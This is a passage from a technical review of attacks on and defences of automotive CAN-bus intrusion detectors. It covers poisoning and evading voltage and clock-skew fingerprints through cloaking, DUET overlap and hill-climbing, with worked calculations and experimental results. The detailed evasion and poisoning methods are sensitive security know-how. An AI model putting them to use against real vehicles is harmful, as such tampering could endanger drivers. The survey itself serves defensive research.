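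Surprisingly, the attacker who knew least did far better than the one who lacked only the model, probably because a change designed to work for many possible readings also transfers better to an unknown model. But the anomalies in the water experiment were normal readings with random noise added, so there was no specific physical aim to preserve, and the size of the change is only a rough substitute for its effect.

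### Deceiving a detector and a rule checker together

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) dealt with the attack's effect more directly in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They worked with two water testbeds, where a neural network predicts the plant's next state and a cumulative sum tracks the network's errors. In the purification plant, 23 fixed rules run alongside the network. One requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level falls to 500 millimetres or below.

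Altered data that evades the neural network may still fail a rule check. Adversarial examples are usually built by changing data in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest. A valve is either open or closed, so it cannot be changed in small steps. Jia and colleagues therefore added a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to find valve and pump states that pass the rules. The combined attack reduced the detectors' accuracy by about 50 per cent on average. They assumed that the attacker knew the neural network completely but could learn only whether a given set of data passed the rule checker.

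They also recalculated the correct label after adding the disguise. For example, a tank level above 1,100 millimetres counts as a successful attack, so the disguised attack must still produce that level. Too much noise, or a change to the wrong valve, could turn it into a different attack or no attack. A car also has two-state values, such as a brake switch, with similar links to continuous readings.

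All these methods assume that the attacker can choose the altered values. An attacker can choose message contents and, for the most part, sending times, but not a single ECU's voltage. The evasion problem may therefore have no solution for a voltage detector, and the attacker's alternative is to change the model.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that poisoning of anomaly detectors for industrial plants has been studied directly much less than evasion. The main earlier work it cites, by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, concerns neural networks that keep learning in operation. Such studies do not fully cover contaminated recordings in the original training set. In a car, a detector that keeps learning could be poisoned by bad data arriving over the bus, whereas contaminated training data would already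 be in the manufacturer's recordings.

Bhatia, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Voltage-Based Intrusion Detection on Automotive CAN*, formulate the problem for a voltage detector that retrains. Their attacker controls two ECUs and can use them to distort the voltage the detector measures. Let u be the amount of distortion in the victim's signals during training, and v the amount in the impostor's signal x(v) later. In simplified notation, the attacker chooses u and v to maximise

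Pr[model θ(u) attributes x(v) to the victim]

subject to

θ(u) = the model with the smallest training error on the distorted data D(u)

F(training signals) ≤ τ and F(x(v)) ≤ τ

where F measures how unusual a signal looks.

Poisoning is a two-level problem, with one optimisation inside another. The attacker chooses the training data, and the detector then fits its model to them by its own criterion. To evaluate a choice exactly, the attacker would have to know what the detector would learn from it. Bhatia and colleagues consider a general formula for the best choice extremely difficult to find, so they measured success by experiment.

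Poisoning tends to be gradual because of the limits on F. A large distortion would raise an alarm before the detector learned from it, but a small one passes and makes the next small one look normal. How long this takes depends on the retraining schedule. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that poisoning takes a few seconds against Viden, which learns from each message, and a few days against a detector that retrains daily.

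### A worked example with a moving average

A much simpler detector makes the arithmetic visible. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from a real vehicle. The detector keeps a voltage profile c for one ECU and accepts a reading x if it lies within 10 millivolts of c. After each accepted reading it updates the profile:

c′ = c + 0.05(x − c)

An attacker who supplies every reading shifts the profile most by keeping each reading at the edge of the accepted range. Each one moves the profile by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 millivolts, and the accepted range moves with it. After 200 readings the profile has shifted by 100 millivolts, although every reading was within 10 millivolts of the profile at the time.

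Genuine readings pull the profile back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share p of the readings, in random order, and all genuine readings sit at the original value. When the profile has shifted by d millivolts, the expected change per reading is

0.05 × [10p − (1 − p)d]

The shift stops growing at d = 10p/(1 − p), which is about 4.3 millivolts for p = 0.3. At p = 0.5 it stops at 10 millivolts, the edge of the accepted range. If the attacker's share p is larger still, the detector begins to reject genuine readings and learns only from the attacker, so genuine readings no longer pull the profile back.

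Both results favour the defender more than a real bus would. If genuine readings scatter by up to 3 millivolts either way, the first rejections occur at a shift of 7 millivolts, which the attacker can reach on average with a share of 41 per cent. The stalling point is also an average. At p = 0.3, a run of six attacker readings occurs about once in 2,000 readings and would lift the profile from 4.3 to 7.3 millivolts. An attacker who can choose when to send does not have to wait for such a run.

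### Bounds on online poisoning

Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved general versions of these results in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector accepts a point as normal if it lies within a fixed radius of the centre, which is the average of the training points. They measure the centre's shift in radii. In the table, n is the number of points in the detector's memory, i is the number of points added by the attacker, ν is the attacker's share of new data, and α is the highest false alarm rate at which the detector continues learning. The example corresponds to a radius of 10 millivolts and n = 20.

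| Conditions | Largest shift, in radii | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies all data; memory grows without limit | ln(1 + i/n) | 100 mV takes about 440,000 readings |
| Attacker supplies all data; memory has a fixed size | i/n | 100 mV takes 200 readings |
| Attacker supplies share ν; detector accepts all genuine data | ν/(1 − ν), on average | 4.3 mV at ν = 0.3 |
| As above, but genuine data can fall outside the radius; learning stops above α | (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)), on average | 4.4 mV at ν = 0.3 and α = 1% |

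Unlimited memory gives strong protection but makes the detector slow to adapt to real drift. The optional update in *vProfile* has unlimited memory, but its threshold can rise, whereas the proof assumes a fixed radius. An average with a forgetting factor of 0.9995 behaves roughly like a memory of 2,000 points. An attacker who supplies all the data would need 20,000 readings to shift that average by ten radii, which takes less than seven minutes for a message sent 50 times a second.

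Choosing which old point to discard does not stop attack points from shifting the detector. Kloft and Laskov simulated replacing the stored point nearest to the new one, which they expected to help because it preserves the variety of the data. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions. This is a reason against using many features in a fingerprint, at least with that rule.

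They checked the bounds on recorded web traffic with 20 kinds of attack. The predicted minimum share of traffic an attacker would need was between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent, depending on the attack. For one attack with a prediction of 15.2 per cent, a simulated attacker failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent.

This protection is weaker on a CAN bus than on a website. Other visitors to a website also supply data, which limits the attacker's share. In a masquerade attack on a CAN bus, the only legitimate sender is silent, so the attacker supplies all the readings for the identifier. The attacker's share, ν, is then 1, and the bound for a limited share no longer applies.

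The model suits timing better than voltage because it lets the attacker place a reading anywhere within the accepted range. In Bhatia and colleagues' voltage attack, the attacker instead distorted 60 to 87 per cent of the victim's own signals on four test platforms. This exceeds the one-half limit in the example, but that limit applies to a moving average, not to the classifiers they attacked.

### Stopping the learning when something looks wrong

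Kloft and Laskov's last bound relies on a safeguard. As a poisoned centre moves away, genuine data begin to fall outside the radius and false alarms increase. If the false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α, the detector returns to an earlier safe model and temporarily stops learning. To measure this rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, before training on them.

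In a car, a model with the same one-day delay could raise false alarms without any attack, given how far Popa and colleagues saw voltages drift within an hour of driving. Someone would also need to identify the false alarms, and a car has no operator to do it. An attacker could trigger the safeguard on purpose, freezing the model, and then wait for normal drift to make its alarms unreliable.

A separate drift monitor could check the data for suspicious changes before retraining. But *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that many common monitors do not detect some specially constructed drifts, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the data are clean. Because these constructions may be numerically unstable, the result does not establish that an attacker could produce them with real signals.

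### How an alarm counter changes the odds

According to Bhatia and colleagues, Scission adds 4 to a counter for each suspicious message, subtracts 1 for each good one, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 200.

Let s now be the share of the attacker's messages that the detector accepts. The expected change per message is

4(1 − s) − s = 4 − 5s

This is zero at s = 0.8. An attacker with a higher acceptance rate pushes the counter down on average. At s = 0.76, the counter rises by an average of 0.2 per message, so the alarm is raised after about 1,000 messages. For a brake message sent every 10 milliseconds, that is about 10 seconds, which Bhatia and colleagues consider long enough to cause an accident.

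A designer might accept this weakness because the same setting lets the counter tolerate frequent false alarms. If the detector wrongly suspects a share q of genuine messages, the counter changes by an average of 5q − 1 per message, so it tolerates false alarms on almost one message in five. Adding 19 instead of 4 would raise the attacker's break-even rate to 95 per cent, but the counter would then tolerate false alarms on fewer than one genuine message in twenty.

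The time to an alarm varies between attacks. If the outcomes are independent, its standard deviation at s = 0.76 is about 340 messages, so delays of 7 or 13 seconds would be common. The boundary at 80 per cent is gradual. At exactly that rate the counter fluctuates, and if it cannot fall below zero, it will exceed 200 after about 10,000 messages on average, or 100 seconds. At 85 per cent, an alarm is extremely unlikely.

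However, the outcomes are probably not independent, because the attack depends on precise timing, which a busy bus can disrupt for several messages in a row. Fifty-one consecutive failures would take the counter from zero to 204 in about half a second, whatever the long-run average.

The calculation also counts only the attacker's messages. If one counter covered the whole bus, genuine messages from other ECUs would keep reducing it. The counter's expected change would then be negative whenever the attacker sent fewer than one in five of the messages, even if the detector recognised every false one.

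## Attack experiments on test benches and real cars

The formal models assume that an attacker can produce any signal the calculation requires. Hardware experiments test this assumption, with different results for timing and voltage. Software controls when an ECU sends messages but not its voltage, so an attacker can imitate another ECU's timing directly, while most attacks on voltage detectors exploit the detector's wiring or the way it learns.

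### Imitating another ECU's clock

A detector on the bus infers a sender's clock skew, a property of its quartz crystal, from the intervals between messages. Sagong, Ying and colleagues (2017) exploited this in *Cloaking the Clock* with what they call a cloaking attack. The impostor can observe the victim's timing on the bus beforehand. It then adjusts its own sending interval slightly so that the detector calculates the victim's skew instead of the impostor's.

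The attacker in this experiment has already compromised two ECUs. The attacker fully controls one but can only silence the other, the victim. An attacker with full control of the victim could send false messages from it without disguising them.

Sagong and colleagues built a bench network of three small Arduino computers, which served as the detector, the victim and the impostor. They then connected their equipment to the bus of a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro that the University of Washington had converted into a hybrid. The car stayed in park, but all its ECUs were running and exchanged at least 2,500 messages a second. In both setups, the impostor imitated a message that the victim sent every 100 milliseconds.

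On the bench, the impostor's and victim's clocks differed by about 400 ppm. When the impostor took over without a disguise, the measured skew jumped from −119 to 275 ppm and the detector's cumulative sums began to rise. With the disguise, the skew hardly changed and the sums stayed at zero.

To measure the attack's success rate, the researchers gave each detector 1,000 batches of genuine arrival times, about 33 minutes of traffic, followed by up to 60 batches recorded from the impostor. They did this with 100 separate stretches of attack data. None raised an alarm in either Cho and Shin's timing detector or a stricter one the researchers had designed, on the bench or in the car. If the trials are independent, 100 undetected attacks in a row are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3 per cent.

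The researchers used real signals but joined the genuine and false recordings afterwards instead of carrying out the takeover live. The first false message always arrived exactly when the next genuine one was due, a moment a real attacker would sometimes miss. In a separate simulation with the bench data, a handover error of up to 55 microseconds made no difference against Cho and Shin's detector. With the car data, the impostor could start 6 milliseconds early or 7 milliseconds late. The stricter detector allowed only 1.8 milliseconds early or 0.5 milliseconds late, though even these margins are long for a computer.

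### A stricter timing detector

The group based its own detector on the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the standard that computers use to synchronise their clocks. For a message due every T seconds, the average offset in a batch of N messages is

O[k] = T − (a(N) − a(0)) / N

where a(N) is the arrival time of the last message in the batch and a(0) that of the last message in the batch before. If 20 intervals of nominally 100 milliseconds take 2.0008 seconds, the offset is −40 microseconds per message. The detector multiplies this by N and adds it to the running total with its sign.

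Each batch starts where the previous one ends, so the total over any number of batches depends only on the first and last arrival times. Random timing errors in between therefore cancel, whereas they accumulate in Cho and Shin's total.

Sagong and colleagues' estimates are much steadier as a result. For one message in recordings from a 2010 Toyota Camry, Cho and Shin's method gave a skew of about 273 ppm with batches of 20 messages and 151 ppm with batches of 30, although skew is a property of the clock's crystal and cannot depend on batch size. In another comparison, Sagong and colleagues varied the batch size from 20 to 100, and the standard deviation of the estimated skew was 92 ppm with Cho and Shin's method and 0.4 ppm with their own. This supports the suspicion that Cho and Shin's method partly measures irregular sending.

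An impostor does not have to match the victim's interval exactly, because the detector must tolerate some noise. Sagong and colleagues measured how wide a range of intervals the impostor could use without being detected. A narrower range means a better detector. The table gives the width of this range for a message sent every 100 milliseconds, with a required attack success rate of 95 per cent on the bench and at least 99 per cent in the car.

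| Setting | Detector | Width after 40 seconds of attack | Width after 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Cho and Shin | 22.5 µs | 20.5 µs |
| Bench | NTP-based | 11.5 µs | 2.5 µs |
| Camaro | Cho and Shin | about 2,050 µs | about 2,050 µs |
| Camaro | NTP-based | 10.5 µs | 3 µs |

Only the NTP-based detector gets better at detecting an attack the longer it lasts. Its reference interval T is fixed, so an error of one microsecond per message grows to 1.2 milliseconds after 1,200 messages. Cho and Shin's formula predicts each batch's timing from the average interval of the previous batch. From the second batch of an attack onwards, that average comes from the impostor's own messages, so a steady difference in clock speed largely cancels out. The steady build-up in the earlier six-second example therefore requires a fixed reference interval, as in the NTP-based detector.

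The figure of 2,050 microseconds for the Camaro means that the impostor's interval could be wrong by about one per cent in either direction without triggering Cho and Shin's detector. Without any disguise, the interval in the car was off by only 29 microseconds, so by these figures the detector would have missed a plain masquerade as well. The researchers had raised its allowance for ordinary scatter from 5 to 8 to avoid false alarms on the busy bus. Its defeat in the car is therefore little evidence of how well cloaking works, and the result against the NTP-based detector is more informative.

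Even there, a range of 3 microseconds did not stop the attack. The impostor was a cheap Arduino board whose timer moves in steps of 4 microseconds, but its average timing was still close enough. Two minutes is also short for an attack. Over an hour of driving, the range should shrink further, while the impostor's clock drifts with temperature. But nobody can observe how the silenced message's timing would have changed in that hour, so the detector can only compare the impostor with past messages or with other messages that the victim is still sending.

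### The check on paired messages

Cho and Shin's second check compares two messages from the same ECU and expects their short-term offsets to rise and fall together. An impostor can satisfy this check too, by timing its false message relative to a genuine one from the victim, which gives the false message the same fluctuations.

On the bench, Sagong and colleagues set the required correlation so that the check raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of trials. The attack then succeeded in 100 per cent of trials with Cho and Shin's method of computing offsets and in 98 per cent with the NTP-based method. In the Camaro, two genuine messages were so closely related that the researchers could raise the required correlation to 0.975 without a false alarm, which lowered the success rates to 89 and 80 per cent respectively. They tested for false alarms in only 80 trials of about ten seconds each,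 less than 15 minutes in total.

In the car, the impostor was a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, plugged into the diagnostic port. For safety, the researchers did not silence the real message, and they gave the false messages an unused identifier.

They also found that the check applies to few messages. The manufacturer had told them which ECU sends each message, so they could verify the results for 17 messages from five ECUs. Among pairs from the same ECU, 81 per cent had a correlation below 0.6, and only five pairs exceeded 0.9. In those five pairs, the messages always followed each other directly on the bus. If other messages come between them, their waiting times differ and the correlation falls.

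A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two messages come from different senders. Cho and Shin attributed four of the Camry's messages to two ECUs. Sagong and colleagues believe, based on their steadier skew estimates, that one ECU sends all four.

### Predicting when cloaking works

Ying, Sagong and colleagues (2018), in *Shape of the Cloak*, wanted to calculate an attack's success rate without first testing it on each car. The attacker's chance of success forms a bell-shaped curve when plotted against the error in the sending interval. They derived this curve from the noise in the arrival times, the detector's settings and, for the NTP-based detector, the length of the attack.

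They compared the predictions with more than 16 hours of recordings from the Camaro, covering six messages from its brake, steering, parking-brake and body units. The area between the predicted and measured curves averaged at most 3.0 per cent of the area under the measured curve for Cho and Shin's detector and 5.7 per cent for the NTP-based one. The worst case was 11.9 per cent. They recorded only attacks with the best possible interval, and produced the rest of each measured curve by adding a fixed error to the recorded intervals.

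The Camry's bus carries roughly 800 messages a second, about a third of the Camaro's traffic. On the Camry, the model overestimated the attacker's chances against Cho and Shin's detector, because arrival times are less noisy on a quiet bus and the detector is therefore more sensitive than the model predicts. A manufacturer could use the model to estimate how much freedom an attacker would have on a particular bus with a given detector. But the model covers only these two detectors and assumes that timing noise follows a normal distribution.

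### The detector's own measuring wires

An attacker with purpose-built hardware can change the hardware's output voltage directly. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* describes a low-cost module that does this. The permitted voltages on a CAN bus lie close together, so the attacker has few values to try, and the study concludes that a detector which measures at a single point is not safe. Installing such a module requires physical access to the car, so an attacker who comes in over a wireless link has to use the ECUs already there.

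One of those ECUs may be the detector. An ordinary CAN connection passes only bits, not voltages, to an ECU's processor, so a voltage detector needs two extra wires from the bus to the processor's measuring pins. On many processors, software can switch these pins from measuring a voltage to outputting one, so an attacker who takes over the detector can use the extra wires to put voltages on the bus. *Exploring Attack Surfaces of Voltage-Based Intrusion Detection Systems in Controller Area Networks* (Sagong, Ying and colleagues) described three ways to do this, and *Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Voltage-based Intrusion Detection Systems in Controller Area Networks* (Sagong, Poovendran and Bushnell, 2019) added a fourth.

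The four attacks damage the detector's processor with too much current, hold the bus in its idle state, force an ECU to repeat a message, or disturb transmissions with pulses. None of them deceives the learned model. They belong here because they are risks of voltage detection that a comparison of detectors by accuracy alone leaves out.

The test bench again had three Arduino-based ECUs. One stood in for the compromised detector, one sent a message every second and one recorded what arrived. The compromised unit could block all traffic. When it forced repetition, the same message appeared every 132 microseconds, or about 7,600 times a second, which would leave no room for other messages.

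The researchers measured the damaging current in a substitute circuit to avoid destroying their boards. It reached 58 milliamperes in one variant and 83 in another, above the processor's limit of 40. In the stronger variant, the current comes from the processor itself, but an Arduino pin could deliver at most 52 milliamperes, which is still above the limit. No processor failed in the experiment.

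These results depend on the detector's design. Sagong and colleagues note that the processors in a Hyundai Sonata ECU and a Toyota Camry engine unit have pins that can both measure a signal and output one. An attacker could not use a separate measuring chip without an output in the same way. The group's remedy disconnects the wires when an unusual current flows.

The attacker must also have compromised the detector beforehand, and could then switch off its alarms. An attacker can also disrupt the bus without the wires, because any compromised ECU can keep sending messages with the lowest identifier, which forces the others to wait. With the wires, software can also stop transmission altogether and damage hardware.

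### Leading a voltage profile step by step

In the earlier moving-average example, the attacker could place each reading anywhere within the accepted range. A single ECU cannot do that with its voltage, but it may not need to if the detector combines several messages before it decides. Suppose the victim's voltage is 2.00 volts, the impostor's is 2.04 volts, and the detector averages over eight messages. One false message among the eight raises the average by only 5 millivolts, and two raise it by 10. The impostor can produce averages between the two voltages by changing how many of the eight messages are false, without changing its own voltage.

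If the detector also updates its profile with whatever it accepts, each mixture can shift the profile so that the detector accepts the next one. Foruhandeh and Man (2019) showed that detectors which rely on several messages are vulnerable to this kind of attack. They call it hill-climbing, after the search method that approaches a goal through many small improvements. Bhatia and colleagues describe it as an attack on Viden, which learns continuously, and Liu and colleagues summarise the outcome as one ECU passing for another.

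The numbers in the example are illustrative, and Viden uses the distribution of its readings rather than a plain average. The weakness still follows from the slow sampling that makes Viden cheap.

Foruhandeh and Man's own detector, SIMPLE, judges every message separately, so an impostor cannot hide its messages among genuine ones. Its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, was close to zero in the laboratory and 0.8985 per cent in a vehicle. At that threshold, a bus with 2,000 messages a second would produce about 18 false rejections a second. Designers usually reduce false rejections by combining several messages, so a detector that judges each message separately needs another way to reduce them.

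### Teaching a voltage detector a mixed signal

Judging each message separately does not help if the detector has learned the wrong fingerprint, as Bhatia and colleagues showed with DUET. In this attack, which underlies their poisoning model, an attacker ECU works with an accomplice ECU, and the victim ECU need not be compromised.

When two ECUs drive the wires at the same time, their signals add up and the voltage rises. DUET causes this overlap in part of the victim's messages while the detector is retraining. The content of the messages stays correct, so it doesn't reveal the attack, and the detector stores the mixture of victim and attacker signals as the victim's fingerprint. Later the accomplice sends a false message in the victim's name, and the attacker overlaps it with its own signal. The detector measures the mixture of accomplice and attacker signals and accepts it as the victim's.

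The two mixtures only have to resemble each other more than either resembles a normal signal, and the circuit formula given earlier shows why they do. With the same illustrative values, one transceiver produces 2.00 volts, while two in parallel have half the resistance and produce about 2.57 volts. Reducing the resistance of one of the pair by an ohm changes the result by about 8 millivolts. All mixtures therefore lie within a few millivolts of each other and more than half a volt from the signal of any single ECU. If a detector's training data include such signals for only one ECU, it will attribute every such signal to that ECU.

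Kneib and Huth, who designed Scission, had proposed protecting the retraining period with cryptographic codes that prove who sent each message. The codes do not prevent DUET, because the victim really did send the message and the codes cannot show whether another device was driving the wires at the same time. Filters that discard unusual training examples also fail, because most of the victim's training signals are distorted and the distorted ones are therefore no longer unusual.

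The overlap fails for some of the victim's messages, but this also helps the attack, because the detector learns the undistorted signal too. When the victim later sends normally, the detector recognises the signal and raises no false alarm that might reveal the manipulation.

### Results by bus and detector

Bhatia and colleagues tested DUET on a bench with ten nodes and 60 different messages, and on three buses in two cars, from 2011 and 2013. In the cars, two external computers connected to the diagnostic port acted as the attacker and the accomplice. The table shows how often the overlap succeeded.

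| Bus | ECUs or nodes | Share of capacity in use | Victim's messages distorted during training | False messages distorted during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test bench | 10 | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| 2011 car | 4 | 35% | 81% | 89% |
| 2013 car, first bus | 6 | 61% | 60% | 85% |
| 2013 car, second bus | 3 | 34% | 80% | 90% |

Success also depends on how much of a message the attacker can predict. Two signals can overlap without destroying the message only while both ECUs send the same bits, so the attacker has to know those bits in advance. Many are easy to predict because they are constants or counters. A longer predictable part lets the attacker distort more of the message, which makes the mixed signal differ more clearly from a normal one.

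Against Viden, DUET succeeded in more than 75 per cent of cases with only the short control field that precedes the data, and in 95 per cent with three predictable bytes. The best result was 100 per cent. Against Scission, it succeeded in more than 50 per cent of cases with the control field alone and in 76 per cent with three bytes on the busiest bus, the first one in the 2013 car.

Scission classifies each message separately, so every failed overlap exposes a false message. The share of false messages it accepts therefore cannot exceed the values in the last column, which are 89, 85 and 90 per cent for the three car buses. On the busiest bus, the attack fell 24 percentage points short of 100 per cent, and failed overlaps explain 15 of those points. The detector recognised only about one in ten of the false messages that carried the intended mixture. Viden combines eight messages, so an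 occasional failed overlap is averaged out. This averaging makes Viden easier to attack here than Scission, and also makes it vulnerable to hill-climbing.

These figures look lower than the success rate of "at least 90%" in Bhatia and colleagues' abstract. In their introduction, they report 90 per cent against Scission and 100 per cent against Viden, so the abstract's figure appears to be the lower of the best results against the two detectors. On the busiest bus, the rate against Scission was 76 per cent, so "at least 90%" does not hold for every bus.

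The result with three bytes also does not hold for every message. On the busiest bus, 75 of the 88 messages had at least two predictable bytes, but on all three car buses most messages had fewer than three. An attacker who wants to imitate a particular message is limited to the predictable bytes in that message.

On the busiest bus, Scission's counter would raise an alarm only after the delay calculated earlier. The researchers saw no alarm on the other three buses. In the 2011 car, the external computers also imitated the engine control unit and made the dashboard show false engine speeds, without Scission's counter ever reaching its limit.

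### Why another classifier did not help

Bhatia and colleagues repeated the attack on Scission, replacing its logistic regression in turn with a support vector machine, a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees) and naive Bayes (which combines the probabilities of the individual features as if they were independent). DUET performed similarly against all of them.

This is expected, because the methods differ in how they draw the boundaries between ECUs but all received the same training examples, in which a mixed signal was labelled as the victim's. A better method learns that false label just as well. However, the comparison used one set of features, so other measurements might separate one mixture from another.

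Bhatia and colleagues also list VoltageIDS, EASI and SIMPLE as vulnerable because each uses some of the same samples or features as Scission, but they did not attack these detectors. They make an exception for SIMPLE because it adjusts its fingerprints for temperature and supply voltage and may need little retraining. If it is never retrained, DUET cannot corrupt it. However, they doubt that a designer can model every influence, such as ageing, well enough to avoid retraining permanently.

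DUET needs its accomplice because software normally cannot interfere with a message while it is on the wires. According to Serag and colleagues, researchers once thought that getting around this limit by controlling individual bits required special hardware and physical access, but later work did it remotely on many ordinary ECUs.

### Prior compromise, older cars and rebuilt detectors

The experiments are strong evidence that physical fingerprints can be imitated, because one successful attack is enough to show this and the signals came from real transceivers and real clocks. Each success rate, however, describes only one bus with one traffic load. Heavy traffic helped the attacker in the Camaro, where it made Cho and Shin's detector nearly useless against an impostor, but it helped the defender in the 2013 car by disrupting the timing of the DUET attack.

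The experiments cover only four cars, all from between 2010 and 2016, and one of them contributed only recordings. Popa and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier fingerprint studies. A wider set of cars could make the attacks look more or less effective, since an impostor needs less disguise when two ECUs have similar fingerprints, but DUET has fewer bits to exploit in messages that are hard to predict.

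No car was on the road during the cloaking experiments. The researchers found that clock skews in park were very close to those in drive, which makes this limitation less serious. For DUET, the group recorded each bus for 15 minutes with the car stationary and 15 minutes with it moving, and says that the factors behind the timing did not change between the two.

The experiments used external devices as impostors, so they do not show how well a car's own ECUs would perform in that role. Sagong and colleagues, who used a low-cost computer against the check on paired messages, expect a compromised ECU inside the vehicle to do better. Bhatia and colleagues, however, found that real ECUs send less regularly than their bench prototypes, and they attribute part of the lower accuracy in the cars to this. A compromised ECU would also have to do its normal work at the same time. Memory is unlikely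 to be an obstacle, since the DUET program takes up 13 kilobytes of storage.

Every attack in this section assumes that the attacker has already broken in, and most require two compromised ECUs. Bhatia and colleagues argue that this is realistic. They cite one study in which researchers took over a Tesla's instrument cluster, central display and gateway through one malicious wireless connection, and a later one in which researchers did the same with the gateway, body control unit and autopilot unit. These cases show that an attacker can control several ECUs at once, but not how often this happens or whether the ECUs an attacker can reach are on the same bus as the brakes.

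The detectors were research versions, and in DUET's case the attackers had rebuilt them. The original Viden updates its profiles by recursive least squares, whereas Bhatia and colleagues used a random forest of 200 trees trained on recorded messages. Their version measures six features over eight messages, as a Viden-like detector would, but the 100 per cent success rate was measured on that version, not on the original.

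The experiments also targeted one physical property at a time. Bhatia and colleagues suggest combining DUET with the cloaking attack to defeat both timing and voltage detectors, but they tested DUET only against voltage detectors. The combination may be harder than either attack alone, because cloaking needs false messages at intervals accurate to a few microseconds, while DUET needs two ECUs to start sending at the same instant, which on a busy bus depends on when the wires become free.

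## Defence experiments on test benches and real cars

The DUET and hill-climbing attacks work because a voltage detector keeps learning from a bus on which an attacker may be transmitting. Researchers have tried four defences: checking the training data, reducing the need for new data, measuring something that a compromised ECU cannot change, and altering the messages from which the detector learns. The evidence for these defences is weaker than the evidence for the attacks, because several tests used recorded signals or calculations instead of a live attacker.

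### Proving who sent the training messages

Kneib and Huth proposed message authentication codes for Scission's retraining periods. The sender calculates each code from the message and a secret key, and a receiver with the right key can check it. The detector ignores any message whose code is wrong.

Liu and colleagues name Cho and Shin's timing detector and Viden as targets of hill-climbing because both learn from batches of messages. Checking the codes should stop this attack by removing the impostor's messages from the batch, unless the impostor has the victim's key.

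The codes still fail against DUET because they cover a message's bits but not its voltage. A code at the end of a message also leaves the predictable bits before it unchanged. Encryption would make the data unpredictable, but not the control field before it. Bhatia and colleagues deceived Scission in more than half of cases by distorting that field alone.

They also measured how long the codes took to calculate on an Arduino board. For a message with eight bytes of data, a code based on the AES cipher took 0.49 milliseconds. One based on the SHA-3 hash function took 8.6 milliseconds, nearly the whole interval between messages sent every 10 milliseconds. A 128-bit code fills two additional messages, which can raise the bus load by 200 per cent. That would take even the quietest of the car buses in the DUET experiments from 34 to 102 per cent of its capacity. A faster processor would reduce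 only the calculation time. A shorter code would reduce the traffic but give weaker protection.

### Discarding suspicious training signals

A filter that removes outliers relies on most of the training data being sound. In the earlier circuit example, a normal signal has 2.00 volts and an overlapped one has 2.57 volts. A filter might keep only signals within 0.1 volts of the median, the middle value. If 40 of 100 training signals are overlapped, the median is 2.00 volts and the filter removes those 40. If 60 are overlapped, the median is 2.57 volts, so the filter removes the 40 normal signals and leaves a false fingerprint based only on overlapped ones.

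In the DUET experiments, the distorted share was always above half, ranging from 60 to 87 per cent. The attack also begins with slight distortion, so the first distorted signals would barely stand out.

A filter could instead compare new signals with a clean recording from the factory, which does not depend on the majority. In a message with 50 zeros, overlap on one zero raises the average voltage by about 11 millivolts, well within the drift that Popa and colleagues saw in the Honda Civic. Overlap on ten raises it by about 114 millivolts, nearly twice the largest shift in that car. A limit on the total change from that recording could catch a poisoned fingerprint before the distortion became large, but it would also reject a replacement transceiver and perhaps one that has aged.

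In an overlapped message, the voltages cluster around two values, one for the bits that the victim sends alone and one for the bits that two ECUs send together. In an ordinary message, they should cluster around one value. Bhatia and colleagues considered a detector that looks for two clusters but rejected it because they expected many false alarms, though they give no measured rate. Harmless messages can also show two clusters when two ECUs with similar identifiers contest priority, and electrical interference can change the voltage within a message.

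Their objection is weaker for a detector that samples fast enough to identify which bit it is measuring. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* describes such a detector, which takes 40 million samples a second, or 80 per bit at the usual bus speed, and ignores those from the identifier and the acknowledgement. In the rest of a message only one ECU should be driving the wires, so a second peak there would be much stronger evidence of an attack. Viden samples too slowly to separate the parts of a message, and neither detector could rule out interference.

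Recognising an overlap also does not show how to respond to it. In *Mitigating Voltage Fingerprint Spoofing Attacks on the Controller Area Network Bus*, Lalouani, Dang and Younis describe an isolation attack, in which a compromised ECU overlaps the victim's messages after training. The fingerprint then no longer matches, and a detector that acts on its alarms may block genuine messages. A check for two peaks could show that a second ECU was involved, but not which one.

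### Correcting for temperature and supply voltage

A detector that rarely retrains gives an attacker few chances to poison it, but drift makes it difficult to retrain rarely. According to Bhatia and colleagues, VoltageIDS performs poorly when the temperature is more than 10 °C above or below the training temperature. *SIMPLE* (Foruhandeh, Man and colleagues, 2019) therefore calculates how a fingerprint changes with temperature and supply voltage and corrects for the change.

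SIMPLE finds each change of voltage level within a message and averages all the first samples after these changes, then all the second samples, and so on up to the eighth. This reduces noise without combining several messages. The correction for supply voltage is a straight line:

F(target) = a₀ × F(source) + a₁

Here F(source) is a feature measured at the present supply voltage, and F(target) is the value it would have at the reference voltage. The researchers fitted a₀ and a₁ at several supply voltages and used a second line to estimate them for other voltages. The feature has a similar relation to temperature, F = c₀T + c₁.

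Researchers lowered the supply from 12 volts to 8 on a test bench with ten ECUs and five types of automotive transceiver. With lines fitted at 9, 10 and 11 volts and tested at 8, the equal error rate was zero for six of the ten ECUs but 2.3 per cent for the worst. At that rate, an ECU that sends 50 messages a second would have more than one falsely rejected every second.

Foruhandeh and colleagues then heated the ECUs to about 50 °C with a heat gun. Straight lines relating voltage to temperature fitted well, with an average R² between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the transceiver, where 1 is a perfect fit. As the temperature rose, the voltage fell in three types of transceiver and rose in the other two. This difference may explain why one ECU in Popa and colleagues' Civic drifted in the opposite direction to the others. It also means that each ECU needs its own correction and its own temperature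 reading. Foruhandeh and colleagues judged the correction by how well the lines predicted the voltages in a second run, rather than by how many impostors the detector caught. Their bench error rates for changing temperatures cover natural variations of up to 6 °C.

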